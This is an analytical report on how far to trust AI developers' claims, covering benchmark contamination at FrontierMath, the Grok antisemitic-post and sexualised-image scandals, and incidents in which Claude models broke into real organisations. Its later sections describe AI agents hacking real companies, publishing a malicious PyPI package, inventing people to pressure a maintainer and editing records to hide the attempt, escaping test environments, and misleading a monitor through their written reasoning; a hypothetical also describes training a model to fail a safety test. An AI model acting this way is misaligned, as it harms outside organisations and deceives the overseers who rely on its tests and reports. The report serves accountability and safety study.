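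Differences in set-up can produce gaps of this size. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Without that memory, it scored 62.7 percent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The drop in o3's score is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it doesn't rule it out, because leaked answers would also produce a drop if the later problem set contained more material that OpenAI had not seen.

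### What the held-back problems showed

Comparing scores on seen and unseen problems within a single test avoids this difficulty, because the model and set-up are the same for both. Epoch first planned to give OpenAI 50 problems but withhold the solutions. This would prevent a model from memorising Epoch's answers, but a determined company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

Epoch restricted OpenAI's access further for Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems added in 2025. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of the 20 withheld. It solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had not received and 11 percent of those it had.

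With only eight solved problems, that difference could easily be chance. But a model that had memorised the 28 solutions should have shown the opposite pattern, so the result is evidence against any large advantage from OpenAI's access. It covers only GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, so it can't show how o3 got its 25 percent a year earlier.

Held-back problems also become less secure with use. When Epoch tests a model through OpenAI's online service, the questions pass through OpenAI's computers, and the company could in principle keep them. The solutions stay with Epoch, so over time a problem set that began with both questions and solutions secret may have only its solutions secret.

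### Correcting the test itself

A private answer key can also be wrong without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, and Epoch AI began an audit, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. By May 2026 the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The version that Epoch AI released on 12 June addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

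How Epoch searched for errors matters because OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. A developer is most likely to notice a faulty answer when its own model has given a different one, so correcting only the errors it reports would tend to raise its scores but not its rivals'. Checking the whole set with models from two companies reduces that bias, and the mathematicians' review reduces it further.

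Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. That left 43, of which 2 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on this version, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI published that score itself. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company says it ran its own models in its research environment or through its online service, and it reports the best score at any level of effort. OpenAI also paid for the test and still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

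Even so, leaked solutions are a poor explanation for a score this high. If Epoch kept its original division when it removed the seven problems, between 13 and 20 of the remaining 41 are ones it had withheld from OpenAI. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of the withheld ones. This argument assumes that OpenAI reported the score honestly and that nobody there had obtained the withheld solutions, but it doesn't depend on how OpenAI used the problems it had.

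Some outside confirmation followed. About a week after the announcement, Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that its problems were now too easy to show differences between the best models. 量子位 reported that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His opinion is useful because a correct answer alone would not show how the model had reached it.

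OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5, another company's model, at 87.8 percent on the corrected problems, while 量子位 reports 90.2 percent. The scores differ by one problem out of 41, which could be ordinary variation between runs, but a competitor's own table is not a reliable basis for ranking closely matched models.

Epoch has since built a test with no answer key for a sponsor to see. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. A model has to settle each one with a proof that a computer program can check line by line. Epoch ran five models itself, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

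Epoch ran the test itself, so it set the conditions and counted every failure, whereas a developer can announce its successes without saying how many problems it tried. An outside run still has limits, because the model may have read published work that contains part of a solution, and $300 may be too little to show the model's full ability.

### From capability scores to safety claims

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer usually wants a low score and can use the same tricks to get one. Tessel could run its virology test 200 times with slightly different prompts and publish the lowest result. It could also test a version that refuses most questions about viruses and release one that answers them. LMArena's remedy of testing the released version would catch the second trick. Readers could allow for the first if Tessel had to publish the score from every run.

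Keeping some test questions from the developer would also help. Suppose Tessel had paid for its virology test, seen half of the 200 questions in advance, and trained Tessel-4 to get those questions wrong. If the model scored 30 percent on the questions Tessel had seen and 66 percent on the others, its average would be 48 percent, below the safety threshold of 55. Reporting the two scores separately would expose the problem.

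A gap between a developer's score and an outside tester's, such as OpenAI's 25 percent for o3 and Epoch's 10 percent, should also be read differently in a safety test. A buyer interested in o3's everyday abilities should give more weight to the lower score, because it describes the released model. The higher score is the better guide to misuse, as with Tessel-4's 48 and 61 percent, so a lower score from an outside tester should reassure readers only if the tester put in at least as much effort as the developer.

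Leaked answers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, might partly reflect old flaws in its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 percent, though the new flaws may have been harder. For a safety decision, a score that is too high is less harmful than one that is too low, because it leads a developer to add safeguards it might not need.

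Some of these remedies work much less well for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users. A model can score well on new mathematics problems only by solving them, but it may recognise a new honesty test and behave well just during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Ordinary users are also less likely to notice that a result is wrong. Llama 4's users could see that the model they had downloaded wrote differently from the one on the leaderboard, but hardly any of Tessel's customers will ever try to grow a virus, so they are unlikely to discover an error in a test of whether its model helps with that.

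A company's conduct on benchmarks is still some evidence about its safety reports. If managers at Tessel chose the most flattering of 27 versions for a leaderboard, they may be just as selective when a bad safety result threatens a launch. The inference is weaker if different staff run the safety tests and can publish without the marketing department's consent. Readers can also check the two kinds of report against each other, because a company wants high scores on benchmarks but low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. If Tessel advertises record scores in laboratory biology while its system card reports that the same model is worse than trained virologists at spotting why an experiment failed, readers have good reason to ask which version was used for each test.

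## xAI's Grok: repeated failures and conditional restoration of access

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use it in its own app, or tag the @grok account on Musk's social network, X, and get a public reply. Grok caused two international scandals between July 2025 and January 2026. xAI announced a fix each time, and after the second scandal several governments had to decide whether to believe it.

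In an earlier, smaller incident in May 2025, @grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot gets before each conversation. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

### The posts of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, @grok praised Hitler, generalised about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

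Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. Later that week the company apologised and gave a more technical explanation, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. xAI said that an update had reactivated old code for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

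Willison (2025) noted that xAI now blamed different instructions from the ones outsiders had suspected. If xAI is right, people who relied on the published prompt had blamed the wrong line. Willison also relayed an objection from Ian Bicking, another commentator, that changing the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, the update triggered the posts, but Grok also lacked safeguards that its competitors had.

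Some evidence for that came from Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft warns customers in its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others it offers directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft gives no scores in the entry, and Grok 4 came out the day after the posts, so these were not tests of the system that wrote them. The findings still make it harder to attribute all the problems to one bad update.

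xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Nobody mentioned the previous day's posts during the hour-long presentation, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The company also released the model without a system card, and there was still none when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote about it on 17 July. The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is 20 August, six weeks after the release, although xAI labels this "last updated", so an earlier version may have existed.

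A model card published promptly would have helped people judge Grok 4, but it might not have revealed the risk of a failure like the one on 8 July. If the fault lay in code between X and the model, a test of the model alone could have missed it.

### The images of real people

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then began asking @grok to undress photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

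The problem had begun before Musk's post. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81 percent showed people who appeared to be women and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics estimated the ages with Google's Gemini model, so the last figure is rough.

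X first restricted the feature on 8 January by limiting some functions to paying subscribers, but this did not satisfy the authorities. A European Commission spokesman said that child abuse material was not a "premium" privilege, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

On 14 January, X announced that xAI had restricted image editing and blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not name the jurisdictions, as DW pointed out. This made the fix hard to check, because a tester who still got such an image could not tell whether the block had failed or did not apply in that country.

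Musk said that day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said that Grok acted only on users' requests and refused illegal ones, and that hostile prompts could sometimes trick it, but xAI fixed such bugs immediately. His denial was narrower than the accusation, since most complaints concerned people in underwear or bikinis, and a sexualised picture of a child can be illegal without full nudity.

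Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that xAI chose to remove Grok's guardrails, or never to build them, for speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, the failure is not clearly one of competence or integrity, because a company can be skilled and truthful and still choose to allow something that other people find unacceptable. Better engineering would not fix that, and neither would describing it honestly in a system card.

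### What reporters got after the fix

Reuters tested the new restrictions twice. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to make the images sexual or humiliating. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. It sometimes complied after the reporters told it that the person did not consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated this finding in October. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests from the reporters.

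The second round is the better test, because xAI may still have been introducing its changes during the first. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but the reporters made so few requests that the difference could be due to chance. They also chose their prompts to test whether Grok would produce such images, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users got them.

xAI's fix did have an effect. Reuters found that the public @grok account was no longer producing sexualised images in anything like the earlier numbers, while the chatbot still made them in private conversations. The company had dealt with the part of the problem that everybody could see. Someone judging the repair by what appeared on X would have thought it more complete than it was.

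### Indonesia and Malaysia restore access

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already written to X and xAI. It complained that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse, when it wanted safeguards that would prevent the images.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the regulator said that X had introduced additional safety measures. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent its communications ministry a letter listing the steps it had taken. The ministry called the restoration conditional and said it would keep checking the measures and block Grok again if it found further violations.

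Both governments justified their decisions by citing X's actions rather than their own test results. Reuters ran its second round of tests between the two decisions and found that Grok was still complying with most requests. This doesn't prove either country was misled, because X's restrictions varied by jurisdiction and the reporters were elsewhere. But a ministry in either country could have settled the question in an afternoon by testing Grok on photographs of a few volunteers.

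The blocks lasted 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia, while Ranbaxy's factory spent more than 17 years on the FDA's list. A short block with a threat to repeat it can still be reasonable for a product like Grok, because a regulator can spot a new failure quickly and block the service again. The same approach would work poorly for assurances based on tests of whether Grok helps people make weapons, because the first sign that such an assurance was false might be an attack.

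### Ofcom keeps its case open

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong. It sent X legally binding requests for information, which a company must answer accurately and completely or risk a fine.

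In February, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom's researchers would use the service through accounts and devices that the agency controlled. This is the clearest case of an authority arranging its own test of Grok.

The law limited what Ofcom could do with the results. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the act covers images that users share with each other but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images. Its powers were weakest over private conversations, where Reuters had found that the fix fell short. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, opened a separate investigation that covers xAI as well as X and includes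 the safeguards in Grok's development.

By 14 October, Ofcom had made no finding on the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had discovered a different fault, which let some users see pornography without proving their age. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography without deciding whether X had broken the law. The investigation into illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, continued.

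X does have to report regularly to Ofcom on illegal hate and terrorist posts. In May it committed to measures that include a target for how fast it reviews these posts, and it agreed to supply performance data every quarter for a year. These commitments are separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). In October Ofcom said that X had become faster but that it still had serious concerns about how well X removed such posts. With the data, Ofcom could credit X for the improvement without accepting that the problem was over.

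### The European Commission and California

On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed Grok before adding it to the platform. DW reported that a senior official said there were grounds to believe that X had not, and that xAI's January changes did not resolve every risk.

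X's risk reports are a reason for doubt. Vergnolle read three years of them and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. The reports may have been accurate about the services X examined, but a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the platform as a whole.

The Commission saw no need for emergency measures because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. It had also ordered the company to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, which would let investigators compare X's later explanations with what its staff wrote at the time. The case was still undecided in early December.

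In September 2025, more than three months before Grok's next failure, the Commission had also asked X about the antisemitic posts.

In a different case, where it had already found infringements, the Commission accepted an action plan from X, although an advisory board of national regulators thought the audit arrangements insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*, the company has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. The Commission also told X what else to consider and promised to watch those points closely.

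California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later, demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. X disputed the allegations but confirmed that it had introduced new restrictions, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Bonta sent the letter after X had announced its fix, so he evidently did not think the announcement was enough.

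### System cards before and after the images

xAI had become more punctual with its system cards by the time of the image scandal. It dated the card for Grok 4 Fast 19 September 2025 and said that it had tested the model before release. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it again described tests before deployment, in three categories: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that can serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Users began mass-producing sexualised images about six weeks later.

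xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, follows a new safety framework. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and it assesses capabilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. xAI dates the framework to 2025, so it was not a response to the investigations that began in January.

xAI changed the emphasis of its card for Grok 4.5, writing that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The company adds that it does not restrict any legitimate use. It also describes Grok 4.5 as a mainly text-based model that accepts images to understand them. Readers could learn little about a photo-editing tool from even a thorough safety evaluation of such a model.

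xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) does report safety results, and xAI corrected some of them. Five days after the card's original date of 12 August, it revised the results of four tests, including one on self-harm and one called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. The changelog gives neither the old figures nor the reason, so readers can't tell from it whether the errors had made Grok look safer or more dangerous.

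The outsiders who exposed Grok's problems had little or no special access. AI Forensics collected public posts, the Reuters reporters typed requests as any user could, and Ofcom planned to use its own accounts. Such access is enough to find out whether a product refuses a request, but not to check a score against xAI's records or see how its staff prepare an update. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, readers have reason to ask how much testing xAI did for that year's cards.

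### What buyers did

On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials must have prepared the contract well before then, so the timing is weak evidence of how they weighed the posts.

The posts seem to have mattered more to the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. *Wired* reported that the GSA had planned to offer Grok that summer and dropped xAI after the posts. In September the GSA reached an agreement with xAI anyway, at 42 cents per agency. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

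A government department has some reason to discount the public scandals, because it can run the language model without the @grok account or the image editor and can write its own prompt. Microsoft's results are more relevant to such a buyer because they concern the model itself. But the department would still depend on xAI to test each update before release, and xAI attributed the July posts to a faulty update.

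## Anthropic after its models breached outside organisations

Reporters, researchers and ordinary users exposed most of Grok's failures, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found and published its own. On 21 July 2026 its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests only after that disclosure, on 23 July, and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations.

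### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the simulated networks. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

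In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which happened to have the same name as a real company's website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each of these runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible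 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The incident began as a competence failure. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have prevented the break-ins, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and went public on 30 July. The longer delay was in finding the incidents, since the first break-in happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet, and its disclosure deserves more credit as a result. However, Anthropic searched in response to OpenAI's news, so the search is weak evidence about whether it would have found the break-ins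 on its own.

### What the British institute saw

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the same model, Mythos 5, had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

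Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

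AISI took part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, had disabled the developers' hacking filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the task seemed impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

These results help in judging Anthropic because AISI doesn't sell Claude and its tests took place under different circumstances. In July Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It argued that the models had been told there was no internet, so they could reasonably take real systems for part of the exercise. That explanation fits AISI's tests less well, since AISI had opened the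 internet connection so that agents could download tools. AISI was still unsure how far the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario.

The institute's findings also count against the idea that the developers' disclosures were a stunt to show off how powerful their models were, because a stunt would not explain why a government tester's own security alarm went off. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators had wondered whether the disclosures were such a stunt.

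### The account that Anthropic revised

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during another exercise built by the same partner. So the first known break-in had gone undetected for at least six months, not three.

The July search had missed one of the four incidents because the AI agents Anthropic used to choose which records to examine overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for a review of the incidents by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, extending far beyond its hacking tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and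 nothing else as serious.

The company also withdrew much of its July explanation. It had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic had changed its mind because of several experiments. In one, researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In about 1 percent of its steps during the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly described what it was seeing as real.

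In another experiment, the researchers replayed the attack from the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, but gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45 percent of replays. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet.

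Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. This overturned the most encouraging part of the July post, where Anthropic had found reason for "cautious optimism" in the fact that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model kept attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped by luck in the original run.

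The September account was worse for Anthropic in other ways. Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as copying them, which the company had not mentioned in July. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had also chosen between two versions of it, one trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done and one trained without them. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

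Admissions like these are easy to believe because they go against the developer's interest, as does a failed test reported by a distrusted developer. On 10 September Anthropic corrected two further errors, about how long the package had been online and how many systems the research model had entered. Both errors had made the incidents sound worse than they were, which suggests that Anthropic made them through haste rather than to look good.

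Anthropic stressed that in the four incidents Claude had never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. This assessment left out the British tests, in which AISI had seen both kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's reassurances may be accurate about the four incidents, but a reader would be wrong to take them as a description of Mythos 5.

### Repairs, and what came before them

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, described what the company had paused and changed. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for succeeding.

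| Step | When it began | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | After the incidents came to light | Resumed under new rules for partners |
| Stop Anthropic's own hacking tests | 23 July | Resumed, with live monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Pause higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | After the incidents came to light | Mostly resumed; some still waiting for manual review or a better monitor |
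| Freeze changes to reinforcement learning environments and rebuild the software behind them | April | Freeze ended after about a month |
| Move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | April | Most teams had met their goals by early summer |

Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had paused some advanced training. The pause lasted several weeks and covered only the riskier environments.

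Anthropic moved the engineers and froze the environments before it knew about any of the break-ins, so neither step is evidence of how it responded to them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presents the engineers' move as a response. The April work is evidence that Anthropic took security seriously before it faced outside scrutiny, but Anthropic conceded that the work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

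The new rules for partners fit the cause better. Tests should run without internet access by default, and someone has to verify this before each one. Partners must confirm that the task can be solved, and should have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the real test. They also have to state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a false statement that there is no access gives the model a reason to explain away evidence to the contrary.

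By September, Anthropic had run its new live monitor on records of the incidents and reported that it reliably caught the behaviour. One would expect this result, since the monitor's builders already knew what to look for. It shows that the same accident would probably not happen again, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind.

### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

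Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews records after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, did much worse. When Anthropic tried it on the PyPI attack, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the model's reasoning removed from the record, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

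AI developers use a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, as a main source of evidence about what the model is trying to do. Training can make this evidence less reliable. If the software that assigns rewards can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good score, including innocent explanations for bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning from affecting rewards.

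In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought in "a fraction of runs". It blamed several misconfigurations and said it had added technical safeguards when it rebuilt its training software in the spring. It did not name the models in that post or say how large the fraction was.

Those details matter a good deal for later safety claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, that 80 percent of such models show it in their reasoning, and that safe models never show signs of it. If a model's reasoning shows no such signs, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 2. If accidental training halves the 80 percent rate, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. Readers who don't know which models were affected have to treat clean reasoning as somewhat weaker evidence of safety for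 every Claude model trained before the repair.

Training on reasoning would be expected to teach a model to sound innocent, so the discount applies mostly to reasoning that makes the model look good. Opus 4.7's written recognition that it was attacking a real company is still good evidence, but its claim that the company must be part of the exercise deserves less weight.

Anthropic's publications about the incidents do not link the accidental training to Mythos 5's excuses. A model may also reason badly without having learned to hide anything. But in September Anthropic still called reading the model's actions and reasoning its main method. It trusted the model's reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other techniques because researchers have the most experience with them. The replays and the tests of what a model's internal activity represents do not rely on the model's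 own account, though Anthropic found them harder to interpret.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk here means the chance that misaligned actions by the company's models would play a large part in causing serious harm. The card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three break-ins and the day after it stopped its hacking tests. The card's summary and its section on alignment risk, both presumably written earlier, do not mention the break-ins.

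Anthropic based the rating partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and that its tendencies were no more worrying, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same underlying model, according to their joint card (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic was comparing Opus 5 with the model that had put malware on PyPI.

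Anthropic published its next major card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. It rated the risk "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Anthropic had first made the change in a company-wide Risk Report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

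The newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. In the September assessment, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a different set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment 59 percent of the time and Opus 5 tried 15 percent of the time, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic's own tests have so far been consistent with the July card's claim that Opus 5 was better aligned than Mythos 5 on most measures.

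Anthropic had instead lost some confidence in its tests. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Of the four kinds of failure, this was probably the one in which the results are reported accurately but the test doesn't cover the right situation. Nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A developer that discovers such a gap should become less certain about every model it has tested in the same way, including those that behaved well. By raising the rating, Anthropic treated its own results with the same caution an outsider would.

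The ratings are still hard for anyone outside Anthropic to use, because the company attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" in these passages. The words have caused confusion before. The summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the risk "low" while a later section called it "very low", and on 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later it raised its overall rating to "low", but still released the new models.

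Outsiders checked parts of the two cards, but apparently not the ratings. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, while AISI tested the model's hacking ability and some of its behaviour. Anthropic cites no outside confirmation where it gives the new rating in the September card. It mentions METR's testing just before, but that testing supports a separate assessment.

### A pledge to pause, withdrawn in February

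Anthropic was not bound by any promise to pause training that summer. In February 2026 it had revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now also publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but missing one would embarrass the company without halting its work.

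The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic made a related argument in August, when it said it could put safety ahead of speed within its own company, but that slowing the whole field would need coordination between governments and industry. It said it wanted a lawful and verifiable way to slow the field as soon as possible. The February rule is weak because it excuses a company from pausing when it has no lead, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest and a pledge would be most useful.

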